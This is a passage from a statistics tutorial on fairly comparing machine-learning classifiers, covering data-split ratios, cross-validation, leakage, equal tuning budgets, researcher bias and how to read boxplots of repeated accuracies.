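| 60/40 | 600 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 70/30 | 700 | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| 80/20 | 800 | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| 90/10 | 900 | 91.2% | 89.2% |

A researcher will recommend the forest after using a 50/50 split, but the network after using an 80/20 split. Each recommendation is right for the training size tested. If the final model will be trained on all 1,000 examples, the 80/20 result is the better guide, because the network is 2.4 points ahead at that size according to the formulas.

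A similar reversal occurred on real data in *Optimal Ratio for Data Splitting* (Joseph, 2022), which compared four methods for predicting the strength of concrete, using 30 splits at each of two ratios. Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth curves, had lower errors than a random forest with a 90/10 split but seemed to have higher errors with a 50/50 split. The same method was the best of the four at both ratios.

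### Testing several ratios

Comparisons repeated at several ratios are not independent, because they all draw on the same examples, yet some studies treat agreement between them as extra evidence. A random training set of 700 and another of 800, drawn from the same 1,000 examples, share 560 on average. If this dataset happens to favour the network, the network will probably do better at 70/30, 80/20 and 90/10 alike.

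Choosing the ratio with the best test scores probably also makes the reported accuracies too high. *A Sampling Strategy Benchmark for Machine-Learning-Based Seismic Liquefaction Prediction* (2025) trained seven classifiers to predict where an earthquake will make wet soil behave like a liquid. All seven had their best test results at 80/20, so the study adopted that ratio. An unusually easy test set at 80/20, or a hard one at 90/10, is a more likely explanation than extra training data making all seven worse, since it would affect every classifier at once. For three of them, including the neural network and the decision tree, the score fell, rose and fell again as the training share grew, which also looks more like noise than an effect of more training data.

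Using several train/test ratios gives a rough learning curve, and keeping the test set fixed as the training set grows makes the curve much clearer. The researcher can hold out 200 examples, train each classifier on 200, 400, 600 and 800 of the others, and repeat this on new splits. Within each split, every point on the curve uses the same test examples, so the differences between points come mostly from the amount of training data. If the forest's lead shrinks steadily as the training set grows, the ranking may reverse with more data.

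### Published rules for the ratio

*Sample Observed Effects* (2021) identifies two common justifications for an 80/20 split. One is a scaling law that Isabelle Guyon published in 1997. The other is the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 80% of effects come from 20% of causes. That principle has no bearing on how precisely a test set measures accuracy.

Guyon's law concerns validation data, not test data. *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (Amari, Murata and colleagues, 1997) describes the best validation share under this law as inversely proportional to the square root of the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of classifiers is by the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. The paper derives a rule with the same scaling for early stopping in neural networks, assuming plenty of data and a network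 that can represent the true pattern. In one case, the rule reserves only 7% of the examples. That may be enough to decide when to stop training, but a test set of 70 examples would have 3.6 points of noise at 90% accuracy.

In *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, Kearns studied the related problem of choosing how complex a model should be. The best share of data to hold out falls as the true pattern becomes more complex relative to the sample size, but a single fixed share works almost as well over a wide range of problems.

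Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, wanted a split that would bring the test score as close as possible to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the full dataset. They divided the squared error of this estimate into three parts: the variation in true accuracy between training sets, the binomial noise of the test set, and the squared bias from training on fewer examples. They then simulated gene-expression studies with 50, 100 or 200 patients and looked for the split with the smallest total error.

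Using two-thirds of the data for training was close to optimal when there were at least 100 patients and accuracy was at least 85%. When the classes were almost impossible to tell apart, it was best to put nearly all the data in the test set, since more training could not help. On five real datasets, the best training share ranged from 26% to 63%. Using two-thirds instead added between 0.1 and 2.2 points to the typical error of the accuracy estimate. The increase was largest on a brain-tumour dataset, where accuracy stopped improving after about 40 training patients.

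Joseph derived a formula for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. He looked for the test share *γ* that keeps the measured error both low and stable, by minimising the average of its square. For a large dataset and a model with *p* parameters, this means minimising

$$
\frac{2p}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2}{\gamma}
\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad
\gamma^{*} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}+1}
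$$

The first term grows when too few examples remain to estimate the parameters, and the second grows when the test set is too small. The best ratio of training to test data is therefore √*p* to 1, where *p* is the number of parameters in a linear model that explains the data well, not the number of weights in a neural network. A linear model with 16 parameters needs an 80/20 split, and one with 81 needs 90/10. The derivation assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise is the same everywhere. Joseph suggests estimating *p* by fitting a linear model with many candidate terms and keeping the useful ones. For the concrete data, he got 41 parameters and a test share of 13.5%, which he rounded down to 10% because the fitted model had probably missed some terms.

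These rules differ on whether dataset size matters. It cancels out of Joseph's formula, while Dobbin and Simon give a larger share to training when the dataset is small. *Test Set Sizing Via Random Matrix Theory* (2021), which also deals with linear regression, found a much larger effect. On its real datasets, the best training share was very small when data was plentiful and very large when there were few examples per feature. Joseph also cites *Optimality of Training/Test Size* (2015) as recommending that half the data go to testing.

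Much of the disagreement comes from different goals and assumptions. A comparison needs to minimise the chance of ranking two learning algorithms in the wrong order, and none of these rules does that. With 1,000 examples and repeated splits, 80/20 is a reasonable default, and the researcher should fix the ratio before seeing any test scores. With 100,000 examples, 90/10 is usually better because it still leaves 10,000 for testing.

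### Single splits, folds and bootstraps

Once the ratio is fixed, the researcher must choose how to draw the splits. In *k*-fold cross-validation, the researcher cuts the data into *k* equal parts, trains on all but one and tests on that one, until each part has been the test set once. Repeated *k*-fold cross-validation reshuffles the data and repeats the whole procedure. In out-of-bootstrap testing, which Bouthillier and colleagues used, the researcher trains on 1,000 examples drawn with replacement and tests on the examples that were not drawn. The table compares the designs on 1,000 examples.

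| Design | Trainings per classifier | Different examples in each training set | Times each example serves as a test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 1 | 800 | once for 200 examples, never for the rest |
| Ten random 80/20 splits | 10 | 800 | twice on average, never for about 107 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 | 800 | exactly once |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated twice | 10 | 800 | exactly twice |
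| Ten out-of-bootstrap tests | 10 | about 632 | 3.7 times on average |

A single split requires the least computation, and it works well if the test set is large. Many studies use only one. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 healthcare studies in which fewer than 14% reportedly used cross-validation.

*K*-fold cross-validation tests every example equally often, which removes one source of luck. But the number of folds fixes the split ratio, so five folds give 80/20 and ten give 90/10, and the researcher has to finish all the folds. With random splits, the ratio and the number of runs are separate choices, and the researcher can stop early or add more runs if the results are still noisy.

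The fold scores are not independent because the training sets overlap, even though no two folds share a test example. In 5-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples, any two training sets share 600 of their 800 examples. Using more folds does not always make the estimate more stable. Baygin and colleagues note that leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one example at a time, can be unstable on small samples even though it trains on almost all the data.

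Out-of-bootstrap testing gives large test sets, but the repeated examples in each training set add little information. On the invented learning curves, training on 632 different examples would shrink the network's lead from 1.5 points to about 0.3. The repeats can also cause problems during tuning, because if the researcher splits a bootstrapped training set again to choose hyperparameters, copies of the same example can end up in both parts.

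Whatever the design, every classifier should use the same splits. Tuning requires splitting each training set again, as in nested cross-validation. Recording the random seed that produced the splits lets other researchers recreate them.

### Stratification

A random split can give the test set a different balance of classes from the full dataset. If 50 of 1,000 people are ill, a random test set of 200 contains 10 ill people on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so one split might have 6 and another 14. A stratified split draws from each class separately, so every test set has exactly 10.

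In the invented experiment, each class has 250 examples, and each stratified test set contains 50 of them. Without stratification, the number of test examples from each class would vary between splits, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. If some classes are harder to classify than others, this variation would add noise to the accuracies.

Stratification does not add examples of a rare class. If only 10 patients in the test set belong to that class, each one still accounts for 10 percentage points of its detection rate. Stratification also preserves the dataset's class proportions, which may differ from those in actual use.

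### Fixed public test sets

Many fields have an official split that every paper uses. This lets researchers compare a new method with published scores without retraining the older methods. It also lets them protect the test data. Dobbin and Simon mention collaborations in which an independent party withholds the test set while several groups develop classifiers.

However, a ranking on one split may not hold on another. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, retested nine part-of-speech taggers, which label each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. The taggers were published between 2000 and 2018, and each was reported at the time to have the best result yet on a standard split. Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the results on that split, but they could not reliably reproduce some of the rankings on randomly generated splits. Reusing a split for years makes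 this more likely, because researchers tend to publish the methods that happen to do well on the official test set. They concluded that evaluations should use random splits.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits are too optimistic as well, because the test set comes from the same collection as the training set, while the program will be used on new texts. They tried deliberately difficult splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, but even the worst-case splits often underestimated the error on newly collected samples. They would prefer more varied test data, or deliberately biased splits where such data is not available.

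The two papers address different weaknesses. Random splits show whether a ranking depends on which examples of a collection ended up in the test set, but researchers need new data to find out whether it will hold for another source or a later year. Where an official test set exists, a sensible compromise is to compare the methods on repeated splits of the official training data, then report each method's official test score once.

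### When random splitting is wrong

Random splitting assumes that the examples are independent. Suppose a dataset contains ten photographs of each of 100 patients. In a random 80/20 split, the chance that the patient in a given test photograph is absent from the training set is less than one in a million. A classifier can then score well by recognising patients instead of the disease, which will not help with a new patient.

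The solution is to put all of a patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set. The test set will then contain 200 photographs but only 20 independent patients. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about 600 brain-wave recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units if the goal is to classify new people. If a classifier is meant for new hospitals, all the data from each hospital must stay in the same set. Repeating a split that divides these groups does not help, because the scores may agree closely and still all be too high. Keeping groups together can make exact stratification impossible.

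Time order causes a similar problem. A model that predicts next month's equipment failures should not learn from failures that happened after the ones in its test set, so the researcher should train on earlier data and test on later data. The test can be repeated by moving the cut-off forward, for example by training on data through 2022 and testing on 2023, then training on data through 2023 and testing on 2024.

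A dataset can contain near-duplicates even when each example has its own identifier. The same photograph may appear twice with different cropping, or a molecule may be in two source databases. Before splitting the data, the researcher should look for such copies and either remove the extras or keep each set of copies on the same side of the split. Some methods for balancing classes create near-duplicates by copying or slightly altering examples of a rare class, so the researcher should apply them after the split and only to the training set.

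These mistakes may change the models' ranking as well as their scores. A large network or forest can memorise details of particular patients more easily than softmax regression can, so its score will probably rise more when the same patient appears in both the training and test sets.

### Leakage before the split

Information about the test data can also reach the classifier through processing done before the split. This is one form of leakage, which means training with information the model should not have. Scaling is a common example. Support vector machines and neural networks usually work better if each feature has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the researcher computes the mean and standard deviation from all 1,000 examples, the test examples influence the training data. The effect is often small, but it is easy to avoid by computing both numbers from the training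 part only and using them to scale both parts. Filling in missing values can cause the same problem, which can be avoided in the same way.

Choosing features before the split can distort the measured accuracy far more. Suppose each of 100 people has 10,000 random measurements and a class label decided by a coin toss. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new people. By chance, about 20 of the measurements will still have a correlation with the label above 0.31 or below −0.31. If the researcher picks these 20 using all 100 people and then splits the data, the correlations will tend to appear in the test part too, and a simple classifier might be right about 90% of the time there. If the researcher instead picks the features again using only the training part of each split, the average accuracy returns to about 50%.

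In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews that had found such errors and counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The version published in 2023 gives 294 papers in 17 fields. They describe eight types of leakage, from having no separate test set to testing on data that doesn't represent the population of interest. By May 2024, their list on a Princeton University website of the same name had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes 48 of 71 papers in a review of clinical epidemiology, where researchers had used the test data to select features, and 11 of 58 in a review of software engineering, where the time order was wrong. These totals do not show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because they cover only the fields and papers that somebody checked.

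Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, where four papers had reported that complex models were far better than logistic regression. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others had misused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth had included features that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, random forests and boosted trees did not do substantially better than logistic regression. The papers' text did not reveal any of the errors, so finding them required the code and data.

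## How can every classifier be given an equal chance?

A comparison with sound data splits can still favour one classifier if the researchers tune it more than the others. Suppose a researcher spends a week tuning a neural network, then runs a random forest once with the library's default settings. The network's lead may come from the extra tuning, and adding more splits would make the estimate of that lead more precise without correcting for the unequal tuning.

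### Defaults, scaling and early stopping

Some classifiers work well with default settings and others do not. *Which Machine Learning Classifier Is the Best on 18 UCI Datasets?* (Abid, 2018) ran seven classifiers with scikit-learn's defaults. On a dataset of wheat kernels from three equally common varieties, the support vector machine and the random forest both had 93% accuracy. Networks with one, two and three layers had 42%, 28% and 60%. The two-layer network did worse than always guessing the same variety, which would give about 33%.

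Such a low score on an easy task suggests a faulty setup. Abid doesn't mention scaling the features, and the networks may also have stopped training too early. The results show which method works best off the shelf, which was the aim, but they don't show that a forest would beat a properly prepared network on the same data.

Scaling matters because a support vector machine with curved boundaries usually compares examples by distance. Suppose two people are aged 20 and 60 and have incomes of $30,000 and $30,100. In raw units, the squared differences are 1,600 for age and 10,000 for income, so a trivial $100 gap in income outweighs a 40-year gap in age. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and incomes one of $20,000, scaling changes the squared differences to about 7.1 and almost zero. Trees are unaffected because a split at an income of $30,000 divides people the same way in any unit.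 Omitting scaling therefore puts only some classifiers at a disadvantage.

| Classifier | Does it need scaled features? | Settings worth searching |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | no | depth, smallest group it may split off, pruning |
| Random forest | no | number of features considered at each node, smallest group |
| Support vector machine | yes | penalty for errors, how quickly similarity falls with distance |
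| Softmax regression | yes, if it penalises large weights | strength of that penalty |
| Neural network | yes | learning rate, number and width of layers, dropout, weight penalty |

Early stopping can reduce the amount of data the network trains on. Setting aside 20% of the 800 training examples to decide when to stop leaves only 640 for training. On the invented learning curves, the network's accuracy then falls from 90.5% to 89.0%, the same as the forest's score with all 800. One remedy is to use early stopping only to find a good number of passes through the data, then retrain the network on all 800 examples for that many passes. Using the test set to decide when to stop would bias the comparison in the network's favor.

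Comparing the combined vote of ten networks with a single support vector machine is also uneven, so the study should either combine the votes of several support vector machines or also report the result of a single network.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Nested cross-validation keeps the test data out of tuning by using two loops, an outer one that measures accuracy and an inner one that chooses settings. For one classifier and one split of the invented 1,000 examples, it works like this:

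1. Set aside 200 examples for testing and keep 800 for training.
2. Cut the 800 into five folds of 160.
3. For each of 50 settings, train on four folds and score the model on the fifth. Repeat until every fold has served once for scoring, then average the five scores.
4. Take the setting with the highest average and train a new model with it on all 800 examples.
5. Score this model once on the 200 test examples.

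The researcher repeats these steps on all ten splits and averages the ten test scores. To avoid leakage, the researcher redoes scaling and any other preparation each time a model trains. The search may choose a tree depth of 6 on one split and 9 on the next, which is fine because the average measures the performance of the learning algorithm with its tuning included. To get a model for actual use, the researcher runs the search once more on all 1,000 examples.

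Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits. With *K*<sub>o</sub> outer splits, *K*<sub>i</sub> inner folds and *S* settings, it is

$$
K_o\,(K_i S + 1) = 10 \times (5 \times 50 + 1) = 2{,}510
$$

Five classifiers therefore need 12,550 fits. If a network takes 30 seconds to train and each of the others takes one second, the network needs about 21 hours and the other four together need less than three. Replacing the five inner folds with a single validation set cuts the number of fits per classifier from 2,510 to 510, but makes the choice of settings noisier.

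### Why the tuning score is too high

Researchers often report the winning setting's score from the search itself. Like the score of the best of ten seeds, this is too high on average, because part of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose all 50 settings have a true accuracy of 90% and are scored on 800 examples. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and if the settings' errors were independent, the best score would be about 92.4%. Real settings fail on many of the same examples, so the inflation is usually smaller. A classifier with only one setting gets no inflation, so this practice favours whichever method the researcher searched most.

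In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured a closely related bias on 13 datasets. They used kernel ridge regression, a close relative of the support vector machine, with two hyperparameters. They compared tuning the hyperparameters once on all the data, then keeping them fixed during 10-fold cross-validation, with tuning them again inside every fold.

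Tuning once, instead of afresh on every split, made the error rate look lower on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 points. The largest difference was on a breast-cancer dataset, where the error rate was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. On that dataset, the error rates of three classifiers tuned afresh on every split were only 0.2 points apart.

The bias can also make one of several similar classifiers look better than the rest. Cawley and Talbot compared those three classifiers, including kernel ridge regression, on 100 splits of most datasets. When they tuned each classifier afresh on every split, the average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, practically a tie. They then tested a popular shortcut, which tunes on only the first five splits and uses the median of the chosen settings for every split. When only kernel ridge regression used the shortcut, its average rank improved to 1.23 and it ranked significantly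 better than the other two.

Letting every classifier use the shortcut doesn't solve the problem, because it helps some more than others. On a heart-disease dataset, it lowered the measured error rate of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 point and that of a Gaussian process classifier by 0.3 points. The shortcut significantly favoured kernel ridge regression on 5 of the 13 datasets.

Part of the bias remains even when no test examples are used for tuning. In a simulation with separate training and test sets, the shortcut still gave lower error rates, because the median of five searches varies less than the result of a single search, which is all a user with one training set would have. Reusing the same tuned settings across many splits can therefore hide the weakness of a method that is hard to tune.

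### The dispute over 179 classifiers

In one influential comparison, the tuning and test data overlapped. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets and concluded that random forests were clearly the best family. The top-ranked forest averaged 82.0% accuracy, and the best support vector machine averaged 81.8%.

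For most datasets, they split the data in half. They trained each classifier with different settings on one half and chose the settings that scored best on the other. They then ran 4-fold cross-validation on the whole dataset with those settings. In their view, the tuning could not bias the result because tuning and testing used different sets.

Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, replied that the tuning and test sets differed but overlapped. In 102 of the 121 datasets, half of the test examples had already helped to choose the settings. The other 19 datasets came with their own test sets. The four test folds also overlapped with one another. In the smallest dataset, which has ten examples, two examples appeared in three test folds each and six appeared in none.

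Wainberg and colleagues also objected to how the original study handled failed runs. When a classifier crashed on a dataset, the study left the dataset out of that classifier's average but kept it in the averages of the others. Crashing on a hard dataset could therefore raise a classifier's average. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages for the top eight classifiers, using only the datasets that all eight ran on without crashing. The table shows the first five classifiers.

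| Classifier | Original average | Recalculated average | Failed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme learning machine (a type of neural network) | 81.96% | 81.84% | 7 |
| Random forest, tuned | 82.30% | 81.78% | 1 |
| Random forest, untuned | 81.93% | 81.58% | 1 |
| Random forest, tuned over a different range | 81.96% | 81.32% | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 81.81% | 81.30% | 2 |

The three forests use the same software with different numbers of features considered at each node, so they hardly count as three separate successes. The original study's own tests showed no significant difference between the top-ranked forest and the best support vector machine. On the 119 datasets that both completed, the forest led by an average of 0.007 points.

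The recalculation accounts for the failed runs but not the tuning overlap, so it doesn't show how much the overlap changed the ranking. But the untuned forest, which cannot have benefited from the overlap, came third. Forests therefore seem to be among the best methods on these datasets, but the study does not show that they beat support vector machines or neural networks.

### What counts as an equal budget?

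Even when tuning and test data are separate, researchers have to decide how much tuning each method gets. One option is to try the same number of configurations for each, which is easy to check and doesn't depend on the computer. But 50 configurations cover softmax regression's one main setting very finely, while a network with six settings needs 64 just to try every combination of two values per setting. An equal count can therefore leave the network poorly tuned.

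A second option is to give every classifier the same computing time, which suits readers who have a fixed amount of it. In 50 minutes, a researcher could train 100 networks at 30 seconds each or 3,000 forests at one second each. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) recommends multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial when models differ in size. With equal computing time, though, the outcome depends on the hardware and on how efficient the software is.

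The faster method may also gain little from its extra trials, and a long search can even make its results worse. Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 examples each. On average, the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps of the search, although the tuning score kept improving.

The third option is to give each method the effort a competent user normally would. For a forest, that might be very little. In the table above, the untuned forest scored between the two tuned ones. This option comes closest to what users will experience, but the standard is vague, and researchers know the customs of their own favourite method best. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues acknowledged having more experience with some classifiers than with others, and hoped that the ready-made search ranges in an R package would make up for the difference.

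For the invented comparison, a reasonable default is to try the same number of random settings for each classifier, take the ranges from published guides, and report the computing time. If the network's best settings lie at the edge of its range, or its scores are still rising after 50 trials, it needs a larger search, and the other classifiers should get the same. Gerber and Lloyd (2026), in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*, used nested cross-validation with an automatic search inside each training set. They also cite work by McElfresh and colleagues in which neural networks sometimes beat boosted trees when both were tuned equally.

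### How the winner changes with the number of trials

Instead of settling on one budget, a researcher can show the result for many. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a curve of the best validation score that a user could expect after *n* random trials. It needs no extra training, since it uses the scores from a search that the researcher has already run. If *B* trials gave the scores *v*<sub>(1)</sub> to *v*<sub>(B)</sub>, sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate is

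$$
\widehat{\mathbb{E}}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right]
$$

The term (*i*/*B*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the probability that *n* random draws from these scores, with replacement, all fall among the *i* lowest. Subtracting ((*i* − 1)/*B*)<sup>*n*</sup> gives the probability that the best draw is the *i*-th lowest score.

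Suppose a network has validation scores of 78%, 84%, 88% and 92% on four random settings, and a forest has scores of 87%, 88%, 88% and 89%. For *n* = 2, the weights on the four scores, from lowest to highest, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The network's expected best score is then (78 + 3 × 84 + 5 × 88 + 7 × 92)/16, or 88.4%.

| Trials | Network, expected best | Forest, expected best |
|---|---|---|
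| 1 | 85.5% | 88.0% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 88.7% |

The forest is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, and the network is better with three or more. Dodge, Card and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted film-review sentences into five classes by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to about ten trials, but a convolutional neural network overtook it with more.

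The same paper also plotted scores against training time for three ways of giving a network information about words. The simplest scored best with less than two hours of training, the second with between about six hours and a day, and the most computationally demanding with around ten days.

The formula's estimates tend to be too low. The network's best score after four trials was 92%, but the estimate is 90.5%, because drawing with replacement can miss the best trial. Tang, Lee and colleagues proved this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) and proposed drawing without replacement instead. For two trials, that gives the network 89.3% and the forest 88.5%, so the network leads where the table shows a tie. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the original formula on average ranked the worse of two networks higher.

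However, correcting the bias makes the estimate vary more from one search to the next. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) repeatedly drew 15 to 30 trials from a larger search. They picked the worse of two models more often with the corrected formula than with the original, so they recommend the original.

With few trials, the result depends more on which settings the search happened to draw than on the choice of formula. Lourie and colleagues took two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of networks, and one network overtook the other in only one of the samples. They recommend drawing a confidence band around each curve. By their tentative rule, the evidence for a difference is strong if the bands are separate along a substantial part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other method's estimated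 curve, and weak if only one does.

*Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) adds a way to project the curve beyond the trials already run, by fitting a mathematical model to the best scores. This can help a researcher decide whether a longer search is worthwhile. These curves all use validation scores, so the final comparison still needs test data that was not used in the search.

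### When researchers test their own method

Researchers who propose a method nearly always report that it performs best. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of oversampling, which adds examples of a rare class to the training data. SMOTE, a popular technique from 2002, does this by interpolating between existing examples. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that it was the best overall, though 41 of these mentioned exceptions.

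Tuning in these studies was often poor. Among 71 studies, including two that proposed no method, 35 chose the new method's settings, or the amount of oversampling, using results on the evaluation data. Only 9 tuned inside the training data or on separate datasets. One study chose its own method's configuration from 294 candidates and SMOTE's from 2.

The 68 wins don't prove that the new methods are worse than the studies reported. Researchers may abandon a method that loses, or fail to get it published, and some of the new methods may be better than SMOTE. The review also covers a hand-picked set of mostly influential papers. But if almost every study reports a win, a win is weak evidence about which method is best. The claims also can't all be true, because a method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it.

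These figures concern oversampling methods, so they don't measure bias in comparisons of neural networks with forests. Bias is a greater risk when researchers designed the network themselves and include the classical classifiers only for comparison than when they compare five standard classifiers and have no new method to favour.

### Registered protocols and neutral comparisons

The only study in the review that didn't report its new method as better was also the only one with a registered protocol, published before the experiment. It found the method no better than simple alternatives or no oversampling. A single case can't show that registration caused the honest result, since careful researchers may be more likely to register.

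Still, registration prevents some unfair choices. For the invented comparison, the plan would fix the ten splits, each classifier's feature preparation, the search ranges and the number of settings. The researcher could not quietly give the network another 50 settings after seeing it lose. A registered plan can still be unfair, but readers can see that one method gets 294 candidates and another gets 2.

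In a neutral comparison study, the researchers have no method of their own to promote. Couronne, Probst and Boulesteix, who compared random forests with logistic regression, called for more such studies on large numbers of datasets. Intharah and colleagues describe a neutral study of oversampling in which Kovács (2019) tested 85 methods on 104 datasets. The best method beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in average AUC, depending on the classifier.

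A neutral comparison can still have design flaws. Kovács's benchmark left out simple alternatives, such as giving the rare class more weight in training. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues proposed no new classifier and ranked one of their own earlier ones 23rd, but they let tuning and test data overlap.

Researchers who have a favourite can ask someone experienced with the rival methods to choose those methods' search ranges before any test scores exist. They can also run the full search on a plain version of their own network, to see how much of the full network's lead comes from the new design and how much from tuning.

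## What does a boxplot of repeated accuracies show?

Running every classifier on the same splits, with the same opportunity for tuning, produces a set of scores for each one. Many papers present these scores as boxplots. A boxplot summarises how much the scores vary between runs. It doesn't test whether one classifier is better than another, though readers often treat it as if it did.

The table gives individual scores for the two leading classifiers in the invented example. They have the means and standard deviations stated earlier.

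| Split | Network | Forest | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 88.5% | +3.0 |
| 2 | 89.5% | 87.5% | +2.0 |
| 3 | 93.0% | 90.0% | +3.0 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 90.0% | −2.0 |
| 5 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0.0 |
| 6 | 93.5% | 89.5% | +4.0 |
| 7 | 87.0% | 83.5% | +3.5 |
| 8 | 92.5% | 90.5% | +2.0 |
| 9 | 88.5% | 89.0% | −0.5 |
| 10 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0.0 |

### The parts of a boxplot

With the network's ten scores sorted from lowest to highest, the median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 90.75%. The quartiles are the medians of the lower five and upper five scores, 88.5% and 92.5%. The network's box runs from one quartile to the other, with a line at the median, so it covers roughly the middle half of the scores. Its length, 4.0 points, is the interquartile range.

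The lines extending from the box are called whiskers. In the most common style, each whisker ends at the most extreme score within 1.5 interquartile ranges of the box, and any score further out appears as a separate point. For the network, these limits are 82.5% and 98.5%. All its scores fall between them, so its whiskers reach its lowest and highest scores. The forest's interquartile range is only 2.0 points, which puts its lower limit at 85.5%. Its score of 83.5% on split 7 is below that limit, so it is plotted as a separate point.

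| Part | Network | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 90.75% | 89.75% |
| Box | 88.5% to 92.5% | 88.5% to 90.5% |
| Whiskers | 87.0% to 93.5% | 87.5% to 91.0% |
| Outlying points | none | 83.5% |

Other software may draw slightly different boxes from the same scores. For example, a common way to calculate quartiles, which interpolates between scores, would make the network's box half a point shorter. *Visualizing samples with box plots* (Krzywinski and Altman, 2014) explains that there is no universally agreed way to calculate quartiles and that some whiskers run to the minimum and maximum. A caption needs to state the sample size and the type of whisker, but Krzywinski and Altman found that fewer than 20% of the boxplot figures in one journal's 2013 papers gave both.

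The forest's box is half as long as the network's, although both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Nine of the forest's ten scores lie close together, which its standard deviation alone doesn't show because the low score on split 7 raises it from 1.1 to 2.2 points. The quartiles hardly depend on how low that score is, so someone who saw only the boxes might think the forest was twice as steady as the network.

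The boxes show the spread of individual runs, so running 100 splits instead of ten would not make them systematically shorter. A few more outlying points would probably appear, since about 0.7% of normally distributed scores fall outside the whisker limits even when nothing has gone wrong. Larger test sets would shorten the boxes. Most of the spread here could come from testing on only 200 examples, so a long box doesn't show that training is unstable.

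### Three meanings of "±"

Papers often replace the box with a mean and a "±" figure, and the same ten network scores can give three different ones.

| Result | Figure after "±" | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5 ± 2.2 | standard deviation | from the ten scores | how much individual runs differ |
| 90.5 ± 0.7 | standard error | 2.2/√10 | how precise the mean is |
| 90.5 ± 1.6 | half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 2.262 × 0.7 | a range of plausible values for the true mean |

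A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that the multiplier for ten runs, 2.262, is larger than the familiar 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The network's standard error is about 1.3 points after allowing for the overlap between splits, as calculated earlier, so the interval should be almost twice as wide.

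The standard error gives the smallest figure, but it is easy to misread. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, the range within one standard error of the mean is only a 68% confidence interval in large samples, and a 58% interval with three measurements. Habibzadeh notes that clinical articles mostly report the standard deviation and basic-science papers the standard error, so readers can't safely guess which one an unlabelled figure is.

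The standard deviation is suited to describing how much a score may change from run to run, and the 95% interval to describing how precisely the experiment has measured the mean. A reader can calculate the standard error from either, so it rarely needs its own column. A claim that the network is more accurate than the forest needs the mean of the paired differences with its own interval, as Krishnamachari also recommends. None of the other three measures is enough to support that claim.

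### Do overlapping boxes mean a tie?

The boxes don't show which scores came from the same split, so we can't conclude that the two classifiers are equal just because the forest's box lies entirely within the range of the network's box. The next table pairs the same twenty scores in three different ways, all of which give the same two boxes.

| How the scores are paired | Standard deviation of the differences | Network ahead / tied / behind |
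|---|---|---|
| Network's best with forest's best, and so on down | 1.1 points | 9 / 1 / 0 |
| As in the invented experiment | 2.0 points | 6 / 2 / 2 |
| Network's best with forest's worst, and so on | 4.2 points | 6 / 0 / 4 |

The boxplot and the mean difference of 1.5 points would be the same whether the network lost on four splits or on none, but the evidence for its lead would be much stronger if it lost on none.

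Error bars around separate means have the same weakness. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* describes a rule of thumb that two means differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart. The rule is for separate groups of subjects, but these classifiers were trained and tested on the same splits. A reader who applied it here would dismiss the network's lead, because the network and the forest are only about two simple standard errors apart. Krishnamachari points out that two 95% intervals can visibly overlap when the difference between the means is significant.

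### Narrow boxes and small samples

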